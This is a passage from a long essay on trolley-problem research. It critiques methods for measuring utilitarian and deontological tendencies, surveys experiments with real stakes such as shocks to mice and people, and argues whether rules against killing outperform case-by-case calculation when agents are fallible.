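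3. **Infallibility:** people carry out their reasoning without mistakes.

Suppose that half of a group would throw the switch. If all three assumptions hold, half of the group reasoned as consequentialists. Without exclusivity, everyone in the group might have chosen by tossing a coin. Without infallibility, everyone might be a consequentialist who often makes mistakes. Without prescription, some of those who refused might also have reasoned about consequences.

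These objections invalidate labelling people by a single answer. Quinlan and Cohen think they also undermine process dissociation and the CNI model, since both methods assume that a person whose answer depends on outcomes will always choose the option with the better outcome. Checking what happens to the scores when each assumption fails helps to assess this claim.

Process dissociation gives misleading scores for random answers. Someone who tosses a coin rejects harm in half of the dilemmas of each kind, as Ben does, and receives a D of 0.50 without having any aversion to harm. The CNI model scores random answers more accurately. A coin-tosser acts half the time in all four versions, so I is 0.5 and C and N are both 0, which is correct because neither consequences nor norms affected the answers.

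Mistakes have a similar effect. Someone who always decides by outcomes but presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time rejects harm in 90 percent of congruent dilemmas and 10 percent of incongruent ones. Her U is 0.80, which is too low but not badly misleading. Her D is 0.10 divided by 0.20, or 0.50, entirely because of her mistakes. In the CNI model, her C would be 0.8 and her N would be 0, so her score for concern with consequences would still be too low, but her score for concern with norms would be accurate.

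Carelessness could also mislead researchers who compare groups. If Dora answered at random 30 percent of the time, her U would fall from 0.30 to 0.21 and her D from 0.86 to 0.72. Conway describes a similar pattern in people with antisocial traits, who may well answer a questionnaire less carefully. Carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because random answers pull people towards the middle of the scale, whereas the most callous students in Bartels and Pizarro's study went past the middle and favoured sacrifice overall.

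Prescription is the hardest assumption to remove from either model, because researchers have to decide in advance which answer concern for outcomes favours. Baron and Goodwin found that participants often disagree with those decisions. A two-level consequentialist may also accept the facts but refuse to push because she trusts her training. Her refusal will raise her D or N score even though she has that training because it leads to better outcomes, and no formula can correct this from her answers alone.

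Researchers sometimes exclude people whose answers do not fit the model. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* excluded 40 of about 200 participants from its CNI analysis for this reason. Excluding them may be sensible if they were not paying attention, but some may have been reasoning in a way the model does not cover.

Quinlan and Cohen go too far when they say that studies built on these assumptions cannot test the theory. Conway and Gawronski's distracting task could have lowered D instead of U, or affected both equally, and either result would have counted against them. But such results have not always been reliable. Baron and Goodwin found that the apparent effect of a distracting task in the first CNI studies came largely from a single story.

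### Instrumental harm and impartial beneficence

Kahane also objects to these models because even a perfect measure of concern for outcomes in sacrificial dilemmas would miss half of utilitarianism. Someone who would kill one stranger to save five others gives up nothing herself, so her choice does not show whether she thinks a stranger matters as much as her own child.

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017), Kahane, Everett and colleagues divide utilitarian tendencies into acceptance of instrumental harm, which is harming someone to achieve a greater good, and impartial beneficence, which is giving equal weight to everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers. Respondents to their questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, rate how far they agree with general statements about each. One statement about instrumental harm is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if necessary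 to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

In ordinary people, impartial beneficence and acceptance of instrumental harm are nearly independent. Nintil's *a breakthrough in moral psychology*, a blog post about the research, gives the correlation as 0.14, so either one explains only about 2 percent of the variation in the other. People with more empathy, or more concern for future generations, scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Psychopathic traits were associated with acceptance of instrumental harm, and religiosity with impartial beneficence.

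Among moral philosophers, the two were closely associated, probably because philosophers know that classical utilitarianism implies both and try to hold consistent views. Peter Singer, who helped evaluate the questionnaire, scored 61 out of 63, according to Quartz's *Test how moral (or immoral) you are with this utilitarian philosophy quiz*.

Kahane and colleagues chose not to ask people directly whether they accept utilitarianism, because many like the idea of promoting everyone's happiness until they hear what it implies. Their scale identifies people with broadly utilitarian views better than Footbridge does. But they designed it to measure closeness to classical act-utilitarianism, so other consequentialists score lower. A rule-consequentialist who gives half her income to the poor and would never torture anyone would score high on one part and low on the other, much like a devout Christian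 who does the same.

The scale also measures what people believe, not how they decide. Someone could agree with every statement about helping strangers and then choose a charity because a friend recommended it. Conway and Kahane both accept that most people do not apply a moral theory when they answer a dilemma. Conway still thinks the dilemmas are worth studying, because hospital managers, judges and soldiers sometimes have to harm some people to protect others, and it matters whether they feel torn or indifferent. Kahane replies that researchers who want to understand those decisions should use cases that resemble them, since a doctor who killed one patient to save five would be committing murder.

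## Whether hypothetical answers predict real choices

Trolley questionnaires record what people say about imaginary deaths. Someone who approves of pushing the heavy man, or condemns throwing the switch, might act differently in a real emergency. Researchers can't stage a fatal dilemma, but they have staged milder ones in which participants believed they could hurt mice or people, or cost strangers money.

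### Shocks to mice

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports an experiment at Ghent University in Belgium that used live mice in a version of the Switch case. Students first rated how appropriate the sacrifice was in ten hypothetical dilemmas and filled in personality questionnaires. One to two weeks later, each student came alone to a laboratory where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

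Of the 192 students who faced the cages in the laboratory, 84 percent pressed the button rather than leave five mice to be shocked. Of another 83 students from the same pool who only read a description of the situation, 66 percent said they would press it. In Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), Bostyn suggests that people answering a hypothetical question can pick the most socially acceptable option because they don't have to live with the result. He adds that students who pressed the real button often seemed apologetic.

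The researchers also tested whether students' ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted their choices about the mice. An odds ratio above 1 would mean that students who approved more of sacrifices were more likely to choose to press the button. The ratio was 2.14 among students who only imagined the mice and 1.35 among those who faced real mice, and chance could easily explain the second result (p = 0.41). Empathy, enjoyment of hard thinking and psychopathic traits did not predict the real choice either, although students with more psychopathic traits had approved more of the hypothetical sacrifices, as in Bartels and Pizarro's study.

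Students who had rated sacrifices more favourably pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that students who pressed it acted out of "a genuine concern for the greater good". Their data do not establish this, because failing to find a link between pressing the button and callousness does not show what motivated the students.

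### The dispute over the failed prediction

Evans and Brandt (2019) object that a relationship can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the two relationships hardly differ. They compared the two groups of students directly and found no significant difference (p = 0.32). But the comparison had only a 46 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so it does not show that hypothetical ratings predict real and imagined choices equally well.

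The students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately. Plunkett and Greene (2019) subtract one rating from the other, reasoning that a choice between two options should depend on how much better one seems than the other. With this score, the odds ratio for the real mice rises to 1.56 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.077).

In reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) concede that the study was too small to compare the groups. They reject the subtraction because it gives the same score to someone who finds both options appropriate and someone who finds neither appropriate. They also argue that the laboratory group was large enough to give a 97 percent chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the one in the hypothetical group. This seems too confident, because the published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds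 ratio with real mice, which includes both 1 and 2.14. Only about 31 students refused to press the button, so there were few refusals to predict.

Plunkett and Greene also deny that trolley dilemmas have to predict individual behaviour. They compare this demand to expecting an optical illusion to predict how sharp someone's eyesight is. Researchers can learn how vision works from an illusion even if it fools everyone equally, and they could learn about moral thinking in the same way from the contrast between Switch and Footbridge. This is a fair defence of Greene's own research, but it does not support using the answers to sort people into consequentialists and deontologists and then drawing conclusions about how each group behaves.

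Quinlan and Cohen, who reject that sorting, offer a simpler explanation of the mouse results. They suggest that all the students may have used a single process to compare the options, and that the real situation changed only how readily they acted. Decision scientists call this a change in response bias. For example, a radiologist may flag fainter shadows after her hospital raises the penalty for missed tumours, even though she is no better or worse at reading scans.

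This explains the average difference with fewer assumptions, but it doesn't explain why real mice made students readier to act, or why their hypothetical answers failed to predict their choices. If everyone had become readier to act by the same amount, the students who most approved of sacrifices in hypothetical dilemmas should still have been the most likely to press the button. Either the bias changed more in some students than in others, or hypothetical answers do predict real choices and the study was too small to detect it.

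The students may also have doubted that the shocks were real. Afterwards, they reported having been, on average, 55 percent sure that no shock would come. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) suspect that experiments like this one deceive the experimenters more than the participants. However, only 12 students said they had been completely sure there would be no shock, and leaving them out did not change the results. Most students also felt very uncomfortable. Someone who thinks the shocks are probably fake still has a reason to risk one mouse rather than five, but she has less to lose by pressing the button than someone who is certain they are real.

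In an earlier experiment with meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage, Colman, Gold and Pulford had found that real stakes had the opposite effect. Participants could save five children from losing a meal by making another child lose one instead. Asked hypothetically, 91 percent of British and 73 percent of Chinese participants said they would do it. When the meals were real, 80 and 49 percent did. Bostyn and Roets point out that the children would not have had these meals without the experiment, and that any loss would happen weeks later on another continent. Participants in Ghent were in the same room as the mice. These differences may explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested which of them matters. For now, there is no general rule that people become more willing to make a sacrifice when it is real.

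### Shocks to people

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy, De Craene and colleagues later repeated the idea with human victims, in two studies with 794 participants. As Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas, including one about bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a real electric shock, painful but safe, unless the participant walked up to the third person, looked that person in the eye and pressed a button on his or her shoulder. Then only the third person would be shocked.

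This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour, though not strongly. The researchers describe the relationship as moderate, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in his own essay. Together with the mouse experiment, this result makes a weak relationship more plausible than none. Employers or psychologists who used trolley questions to predict a particular person's behaviour would often be wrong.

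The first study varied how close participants had to come to the person they shocked, and the second varied the sex of the possible victims. Neither made a significant difference. The result for distance matches Greene's questionnaires about Footbridge, in which people judged opening the trapdoor almost the same from nearby as from farther away. It provides little evidence about personal force, because pressing a button on someone's shoulder is quite unlike shoving him off a bridge.

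After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier report on 438 participants, gives the figure as 35 percent. Bostyn reports that people's first choice did not predict their second, so the two-thirds who repeated their choice may not have been acting on stable principles. If 79 percent of people picked the more popular option in each round, and their two choices were unrelated, two-thirds would still repeat their choice by chance.

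People who switched were not necessarily being inconsistent. The table shows how many shocks each person receives over two rounds.

| Participant's choices | Each of the pair | The third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects the shock both times | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Redirects it once | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Never redirects it | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Redirecting the shock once treats everyone equally but delivers one more shock than necessary. One participant explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." A consequentialist who cares only about total pain could agree only if they thought a second shock was more than twice as bad for the same person as the first. But a consequentialist who also values equality could accept the extra shock, and so could a deontologist who thinks people are entitled to a fair division of the burden. A single round cannot reveal this concern,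 because nobody has been shocked yet.

Other participants gave reasons that fit the usual labels, such as that it is better for one person to suffer than two, or that they refused to cause harm. Some wanted to leave the outcome to fate so that they would not be responsible for choosing the victim. Others thought pain was easier to bear in company. One said the person sitting alone was already unlucky, while the other two had each other. This participant was thinking about consequences, but most studies would classify them as a deontologist for leaving the two to be shocked.

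Using people instead of mice as victims solved one problem but meant that the victims had to consent. Bostyn and colleagues had chosen mice in 2018 partly for this reason, because they thought voluntary victims would distort the dilemma. The workman in the Switch case has not consented, whereas participants in an experiment may assume that everyone in the room has volunteered. They may then redirect a shock more easily, or feel less duty to prevent one. The numbers were also closer than in most trolley cases, with two people in the larger group instead of five.

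### Strangers' money

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the tracks with money. He recruited 301 people online who had answered six hypothetical trolley dilemmas for him four to five years earlier. Each started with a one-dollar bonus. They saw 15 pictures of a trolley heading towards other participants' bonuses, with zero, one, three or five bonuses on each track, and chose whether to pull a lever. Dickinson then randomly selected one picture and one decision-maker. That person's choice could not affect their own dollar but determined which other participants lost theirs.

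Dickinson varied the numbers to separate several kinds of choice. The table shows, in percentage points, how strongly two things predicted each kind. The first is whether the person had made the same kind of choice in the hypothetical dilemmas. The second is each additional correct answer on a six-question test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well people resist an obvious but wrong first answer.

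| Choice about the money | Same choice years earlier | Each correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always destroyed the fewest bonuses | +13 | +3 |
| Always did so when both tracks had bonuses on them | +7 | +3 |
| At least once left the lever alone when pulling it would have saved more | +18 | −1 |
| At least once pulled the lever when doing so saved no more, ties included | +13 | −6 |
| At least once pulled the lever when doing so destroyed more | +5 | −2 |

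Only the first and third figures for earlier choices are statistically significant, even by the more lenient test that Dickinson announced in advance. It is still striking that people's answers about imaginary deaths had any relationship with their choices about money at least four years later.

The results provide less evidence about moral disagreement than they seem to. About 87 percent of participants destroyed the fewest bonuses in all six pictures that had bonuses on both tracks. Dickinson's percentages imply that only 14 of the 301 ever left the lever alone when pulling it would have saved more bonuses than it destroyed. Of the 40 who did not always minimize losses in those six pictures, at least 26 must have pulled the lever when this destroyed more bonuses, which no deontological principle recommends. These people may have misread a picture, clicked carelessly or enjoyed costing strangers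 money.

This affects how to interpret the cognitive reflection test, which was the most reliable predictor of people's choices. People who scored higher may have thought harder about morality, or they may just have looked more carefully at the pictures. The second explanation fits the fact that they were less likely to make pointless or destructive choices. Dickinson also found that, in the hypothetical dilemmas, people with higher scores had been less likely to choose the best outcome consistently when lives were at stake. Perhaps they saw a much stronger objection to killing one person to save others than to taking a stranger's dollar.

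Contrary to Dickinson's prediction, people with "dark" traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, did not make more of the choices he classed as immoral. They were slightly more likely to minimize losses when both tracks had bonuses on them, though this result weakened when he accounted for other personality traits. The stakes were low, as he acknowledges, and losing one dollar may arouse too little feeling for callousness to make a difference.

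### Deaths in virtual reality

Researchers can use virtual reality to show deaths without causing any. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers and finds a general tendency towards sacrificial choices. The papers include experiments in which teams led by Indrajeet Patil, Kathryn Francis and Evangelos Niforatos compared virtual scenes with written questions. The table gives the share of sacrificial answers in each.

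| Experiment | Case | People | Written question | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues, 2014 | Switch | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Niforatos and colleagues, 2020 | Switch | 60 | 77% | 82% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2016, first study | Footbridge | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2016, second study | Footbridge | 62 | 10% | 63% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2017, first study | Footbridge | 40 | 41% | 54% |

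Francis and colleagues found very large gaps for Footbridge in 2016, but they compared a moral judgment in a survey with an action in a virtual scene. Some people may have pushed the man while thinking it wrong, in which case the gap is between what people approve of and what they do, rather than between imagining a situation and facing it. Participants also knew that the man was a computer graphic. Someone who would never push a real person might push a virtual one out of curiosity, as video game players often do.

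These experiments could also help test Greene's view that emotional reactions make people refuse, but the results so far conflict. In a virtual Switch case with 293 participants, Carlos David Navarrete and colleagues found that people who were more physically aroused made fewer sacrificial choices, as Greene would expect. Patil and colleagues found the reverse. Bostyn and colleagues argue that the mouse experiment also counts against Greene, since real victims should have aroused more emotion and so led to more refusals. But the students only had to press a button to redirect a harm, whereas Greene attributes the strong emotional reaction mainly to acts like pushing.

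### Whether people can follow a procedure

Even if every future experiment confirmed the result with the mice, and five people in six redirected a real harm, this would not make redirecting it right. People's actions are not a reliable guide even to what they think is right. In another version of the experiment with the Ugandan children, Colman and colleagues changed the action required. To save five meals, participants had to drag a photo of one child into the path of the threat, as in Footbridge. Significantly fewer people judged this permissible than judged clicking a switch permissible, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many people did each.

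Behaviour matters more when someone recommends a decision procedure, because a procedure is of little use if people can't follow it. A two-level consequentialist who wants to train surgeons never to consider killing a patient needs to know whether surgeons will follow that training in an emergency, and a deontologist who wants people to respect a prohibition has the same concern. In the mouse experiment, most students managed to minimize harm within 20 seconds despite their discomfort. This provides some reassurance to anyone who recommends minimizing harm, although hurting a mouse takes much less resolve than killing a person.

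The shock experiments provide almost no evidence about whether people can keep to a ban on using others. In both, participants redirected a harm that was already on its way, which the ban allows. A student who firmly believed in the ban could therefore press the button without violating it, as could an act-consequentialist without violating their own view. To test whether people keep to the ban, researchers would need a real dilemma in which the victim's involvement is what saves the others, as in Footbridge.

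None of the experiments with real stakes taught people a decision procedure. Researchers could train one group to minimize total harm and another never to redirect harm onto anyone, then count how often each group departed from its training when the shocks were real. If one group often failed to follow its procedure, its teachers would have a reason to simplify or abandon it, but they would not have to change their view of what makes acts right. Similarly, Railton's timid employee loses his nerve when he deliberates about asking for a raise, but he doesn't have to doubt that he should ask.

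Based on the experiment with shocks to people, Bostyn suggests that we may make better moral decisions by developing the wisdom to deal with uncertainty than by looking for absolute rules. Virtue ethicists would welcome this, but his experiment measured only which choices people made and why. Participants who spread the pain evenly caused an extra shock by not choosing the option with the fewest shocks. Calling that wise assumes that fairness was worth the additional pain.

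## Which procedure does better when the agent may be mistaken

A bystander in a trolley case can't be wrong about the facts, because it is stipulated that five people will die unless he acts, that acting will save them, and that he has only two options. Someone who considers killing a person in real life could be wrong about all three. If such mistakes are common enough, even an agent who cares only about saving lives may save more by following a rule against killing than by calculating each time.

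### Risk instead of certain death

The legal scholar Barbara Fried thinks this stipulated certainty has distracted philosophers from the usual way people harm one another. She argues that, outside crime, almost all harm to others comes from useful activities that put unidentified people at some risk. Stanford Law School's *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions* gives driving as her example. Someone who keeps to a 55 mph speed limit may still hit a cyclist. A limit of 45 would reduce that risk and a limit of 10 would reduce it further, but only a ban on driving would remove it. Philosophers usually reply that drivers need only avoid negligence. Fried says their explanations of negligence always weigh the possible harm to others against the burden of taking more care, which she regards as utilitarianism in different words.

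Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, develops the point against T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that a moral principle must be one nobody could reasonably reject. Her objection depends on what people know when they consider a principle. If they know only their chances, each will prefer the principle that gives her the best prospects. When everyone faces similar risks, that is roughly the principle with the best total outcome, so the number of people affected matters after all. If people instead know how their lives will turn out, the cyclist who is going to die can reject any principle that permits driving, and somebody could likewise reject a principle permitting almost any other useful activity.

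Foot's ranking of duties faces a similar difficulty. An ambulance driver who speeds to a hospital puts pedestrians at risk to help a patient. If the duty not to injure people forbids every such risk, the driver can't take the ambulance out at all. If it forbids only injuries that are certain to happen, it gives the driver no guidance.

Lillehammer summarizes a response that Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless offer deontologists. They treat putting someone at risk as itself a kind of harm, and hold that innocent people have a right against it, though other considerations can override that right. They also extend the doctrine of double effect to risks, so that exposing someone to danger as a means is harder to justify than doing so as a side effect. Fried could reply that deciding when the right gives way still involves weighing one person's interests against another's. But the view still differs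 from utilitarianism, because it can distinguish between two plans with the same chance of killing someone.

The political philosopher Peter Vallentyne defends simple cases in a review of Fried's later book, *Facing Up to Scarcity*. He agrees that such cases alone could justify hardly any principle, but he thinks the remedy is to consider real cases as well. Like Kamm, he values simple cases for isolating one factor at a time. This seems right if the aim is to find out what makes acts right, but isolating factors doesn't help an ambulance driver decide how fast to go.

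### How people judge uncertain cases

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, found that readers' doubts about whether the stated outcomes were certain explained only about a tenth of the gap between Switch and Footbridge. But people do judge sacrifices differently when the story itself is uncertain. Kortenkamp and Moore (2014), in *Ethics Under Uncertainty*, gave 140 college students dilemmas with either certain or uncertain consequences. The students rated killing one person to save many as less appropriate and less moral when the consequences were uncertain.

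A consequentialist might agree with them. If pushing the heavy man is certain to kill him but has only a 50 percent chance of saving the five, it gains 1.5 lives on average instead of four. But uncertainty doesn't always favour refusing. If the push has a 50 percent chance of both killing him and saving the five, and otherwise does neither, it still gains two lives on average. In a follow-up experiment, Kortenkamp and Moore found that neither changes in expected value nor a wish to avoid the worst outcome fully explained the lower ratings.

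*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, suggests three possible reasons why people are less willing to endorse a sacrifice when its results "might" rather than "will" happen. They may give less weight to the costs and benefits, rely more on rules to reduce the uncertainty, or worry more about losses. If they rely more on rules, they do so when calculation is least reliable. Whether that is wise depends on how often they would be wrong without the rules.

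### A model of mistaken sacrifices

Suppose someone believes that killing one person will save five, and that this belief has probability *q* of being correct. If it is correct, five people live who would otherwise have died. If it is false, the victim dies for nothing. The average number of lives gained by acting is therefore:

5*q* − 1

An agent will save lives on balance only if *q*, the probability that the agent is right, is above 0.2. That may sound like an easy standard to meet.

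This condition is much harder to meet if real emergencies are rare. In an invented example, an agent faces 10,000 situations that look as though they might call for a sacrifice. The agent recognizes 95 percent of the real emergencies and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the others. The result depends on how many of the 10,000 are real.

| | 1% are real | 2% are real |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | 100 | 200 |
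| Real emergencies in which she acts | 95 | 190 |
| False alarms in which she acts | 495 | 490 |
| Chance that she is right when she acts (*q*) | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| People she kills | 590 | 680 |
| People she saves | 475 | 950 |
| Lives gained by deciding case by case | −115 | +270 |

In the first column, the agent judges 95 percent of situations correctly, yet about 84 percent of her killings are pointless. False alarms are so common that even a small error rate produces hundreds of victims. She would save 115 more lives by never sacrificing anyone. In the second column, 270 more people would die if she followed that rule. The two procedures do equally well when about 1.3 percent of apparent emergencies are real, a proportion that hardly anyone could estimate precisely.

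The result also changes if the agent has other options. Suppose that an agent who refuses to kill tries something else, such as shouting a warning, and that this saves all five in 30 percent of real emergencies. Killing the one then saves an average of only 3.5 additional people in a real emergency, instead of five. Even when 2 percent of apparent emergencies are real, the agent would kill 680 people to save 665 more than she could have saved without killing, so the rule against killing does slightly better. Hursthouse's virtuous person is slow to accept that she has only two terrible options, and that habit would save lives here.

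The model understates how well calculation can do, because an agent who knew all the figures in the first column would work out that *q* is only 0.16 and refuse to act. The rule beats calculation only when the agent forgets how rare real emergencies are as she weighs her evidence. She might also do better by demanding stronger evidence. If a stricter standard led her to act in half of the real emergencies and 0.5 percent of the others, she would kill about 100 people and save 250, even if only 1 percent of apparent emergencies were real. A complete prohibition is therefore best only if people can't be trusted to apply such a standard.

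Different error rates could also justify different rules for Switch and Transplant. A bystander who can see the trolley, the five men and the switch might be right four times out of five, so turning the trolley would save three lives on average, after subtracting the person killed. A surgeon has to be right about five diagnoses, five operations and the lack of any other source of organs. If surgeons were right only one time in ten, each killing would lose half a life on average. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) asks whether directly attacking someone differs morally from harming her as a side effect, apart from these different probabilities of harm and benefit. This raises a problem for deontologists, who need the killing in Transplant to be wrong even when the surgeon is certain to succeed. Most people still condemn him in that case, but a consequentialist can say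 that their reaction is suited to fallible surgeons and persists even when they are told to assume that this one can't fail.

### Choosing a rule in advance

R. M. Hare's two-level theory addresses this kind of fallibility. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare imagined two extremes: an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no bias, who could work out the best act every time, and a "prole", who can't reason this way at all and has to rely on intuitions and simple principles. Real people have something of both. Hare thought they should use critical thinking, when they have the time and calm for it, to choose principles for everyday life, and then mostly follow these principles without recalculating.

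In the model, the archangel recognizes every real emergency and accepts no false alarms, so he needs no rule. A hospital with less reliable surgeons should consider how often they would be wrong. If 1 percent of apparent emergencies are real, it should train them never to kill a patient. If 2 percent are real, letting them decide gives better results in the model, although the model leaves out the harm done if patients stop trusting their doctors.

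Even at 1 percent, following the rule loses lives in the 95 real emergencies that the agent would have recognized. Killing one person in each would have saved five, for a net gain of 380 lives. The agent gives up that gain to avoid 495 pointless killings. Someone who looks back at one of those 95 cases will see five preventable deaths and may think the rule was foolish, but nobody could have made the 95 good decisions without also making the 495 bad ones.

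### Self-serving mistakes

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a stronger case for prohibitions, based on self-serving bias. He argued in 2008 that people evolved a tendency to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for their own benefit. He concludes that people should distrust their certainty that a killing or a coup is for the greater good, and should follow rules such as not seizing power even when seizing it seems best for everyone. He regards these prohibitions as the result of consequentialist reasoning about one's own reasoning.

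In the model, if such a bias raises the share of false alarms the agent accepts from 5 to 20 percent, she will kill 2,150 people to save 950, even when 2 percent of apparent emergencies are real. At least 5 percent of apparent emergencies would have to be real for her to do as well as someone who never sacrifices anyone. Telling her to be more careful may not help, because the same bias can affect her when she checks her reasoning.

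Yudkowsky applies this to trolley cases by refusing to imagine himself with the certainty they stipulate. He accepts that killing one to save five would be right for a mind that power could not corrupt, but he denies that human beings can be in that position. This explains why he would follow the prohibition while remaining a consequentialist, though he concedes that the killing would be right if the stipulations were true.

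His argument is most convincing where the agent stands to gain. A politician who wants to suspend an election has an obvious motive to exaggerate the emergency. The bystander in Switch gains nothing from the workman's death, and may be more tempted to persuade himself that the five will jump clear, so that he doesn't have to act. People can also use a rule against causing harm in a self-serving way, as an excuse to do nothing.

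Large numbers create another difficulty. If a killing would save 1,000 people, *q* needs to exceed only 0.001. If it would save ten million, even a one-in-a-million chance of success would save a net nine lives on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses how tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, or of extremely serious violations, can dominate moral decisions. A threshold deontologist might welcome the result for 1,000 lives, since it suggests a reason to relax a prohibition when more people are at risk. But someone looking for an excuse to kill can invent a large number as easily as a small one. If claims to be saving millions are much less likely to be true than claims to be saving a few, the larger number may not favour acting at all.

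### Simple rules and limited information

Even an unbiased agent may lack the information she needs to calculate well. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer distinguishes small worlds, in which people know every option, consequence and probability, from large worlds, in which they don't. In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), he places trolley problems among the small worlds. He argues that in large worlds, heuristics (simple methods that ignore some of the available information) can produce better results than trying to find the optimum.

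His main example is the economist Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of choosing the best mix of investments but divided his own retirement money equally among the options. When researchers later compared the two methods, equal division did better, even though the optimizing method used ten years of stock data. The optimizing method has to estimate how each investment will behave, and errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of using the data. With 50 investments, it would need about 500 years of data to do better than equal division.

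The agent can also misjudge how often emergencies are real, even if she makes no arithmetic mistakes. Suppose she estimates the rate from 100 past cases. If the true rate is 1 percent, she should never sacrifice anyone, but there is about a 26 percent chance that two or more of those cases were real, which would wrongly lead her to prefer deciding case by case. If the true rate is 2 percent, she should decide case by case, but there is about a 40 percent chance that at most one was real, which would wrongly lead her to adopt the rule of never sacrificing anyone.

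Gigerenzer also denies that people who can't calculate perfectly should come as close to it as possible. He cites the economic theory of the second best, which says that when one condition for an ideal result can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. For example, a surgeon might overestimate how often a sacrifice is necessary but be too squeamish to kill anyone. Removing only the squeamishness would make the surgeon a better calculator in one respect but much more dangerous.

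This is a good argument against assuming that more calculation always saves more lives, but Gigerenzer doesn't use it to defend a rule against killing. His heuristics are more general, such as imitating one's peers, dividing things equally and accepting the default option. He also distinguishes his view from rule-consequentialism. Rule-consequentialists still want to maximize something, whereas Gigerenzer describes rules that people typically follow unconsciously and doesn't say what their moral goals should be.

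Gigerenzer does not think such rules work everywhere. Parents who divide their time equally among three children every day give the middle child the least time over the whole of childhood, because the oldest and youngest each have some years with fewer siblings at home. Imitating peers can lead people to give to charity or to discriminate against a minority. He therefore often recommends changing the environment instead of the person. He reports that donation rates are 25 to 30 percent higher on average in countries where everyone is a potential organ donor unless they opt out, once researchers account for other influences. Changing the default could help the five patients in Transplant without requiring anyone to decide whether a surgeon may kill.

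### When a good rule misfires

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that simple moral rules usually work well, but argues that people also apply them where the reasons for them no longer hold. He thinks this happens in Footbridge. In his view, it is good that people abhor throwing an innocent person to his death, but he sees no difference in principle between doing so in Footbridge and throwing the switch in Switch. He thinks the reaction is mistaken there because someone designed the case to remove the usual reasons against killing.

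Sunstein's practical examples are more persuasive because they don't depend on a disputed verdict about Footbridge. In one experiment, people chose between two cars. The first carried a 2 percent chance of death in a serious crash. The second carried a 1 percent chance, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the airbag would kill the driver. More than two-thirds chose the first car, nearly doubling their risk of death. People preferred 1.01 percent to 2 percent when no airbag was involved, so the numbers had not confused them. Sunstein suggests that they took a sensible rule against rewarding betrayal and applied it to a safety device, which can't betray anyone. Some parents similarly refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk, leaving their children exposed to a greater risk from the disease.

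The model helps explain why a rule against sacrifice might work for a surgeon but fail for a health agency. The rule saves lives because individuals often mistake false alarms for real emergencies. An agency with good data from very many people has much less reason to fear this mistake. If a vaccine kills one person in a million and saves five, rejecting it leads to four more deaths per million, and the agency can know this in advance. This also supports Fried's complaint that trolley cases are about individuals and not institutions.

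Individuals may also be wrong about when a rule has misfired, so it doesn't follow that they should drop a rule whenever they think it has. Sunstein allows that a firm rule may produce fewer errors than case-by-case judgment, and he doesn't claim that people would be better off without such rules. Gigerenzer objects to the approach more generally, because it treats full rationality as the standard and departures from it as errors. In a large world, perhaps nobody knows what the fully rational answer would have been. His objection has little force against the airbag example, where the choice was between a 2 percent and a 1.01 percent chance of death.

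### The charge of rule worship

The act-utilitarian J. J. C. Smart dismissed much of common moral opinion as superstition, and he thought it was also superstitious for a utilitarian to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. He called this "rule worship". In his view, a rule is only a means to good results, so it makes no sense to follow it when doing so leads to worse ones.

When Smart made this objection in 1956, he described someone who has worked out the consequences, is completely confident that the calculation is impartial, and knows that breaking the rule will do more good. In the model, this person's *q* is 1. But when only 1 percent of apparent emergencies are real, the ordinary agent finds 590 of them convincing and is wrong about 495. If she refuses to act because she knows this about herself, she is using evidence rather than worshipping a rule. An exception for cases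 in which she is sure would defeat the rule's purpose, because she may be sure in all 590.

This defence fails if the agent does know, as the Footbridge case stipulates. Two-level consequentialists can then admit that refusing to push is the wrong act, but rule-consequentialists can't. Hooker replies that rule-consequentialists need not start from a commitment to maximizing the good. They can accept their theory because it fits considered moral convictions better than its rivals. This removes the inconsistency, but it makes the theory depend on the sort of moral judgments that Smart distrusted.

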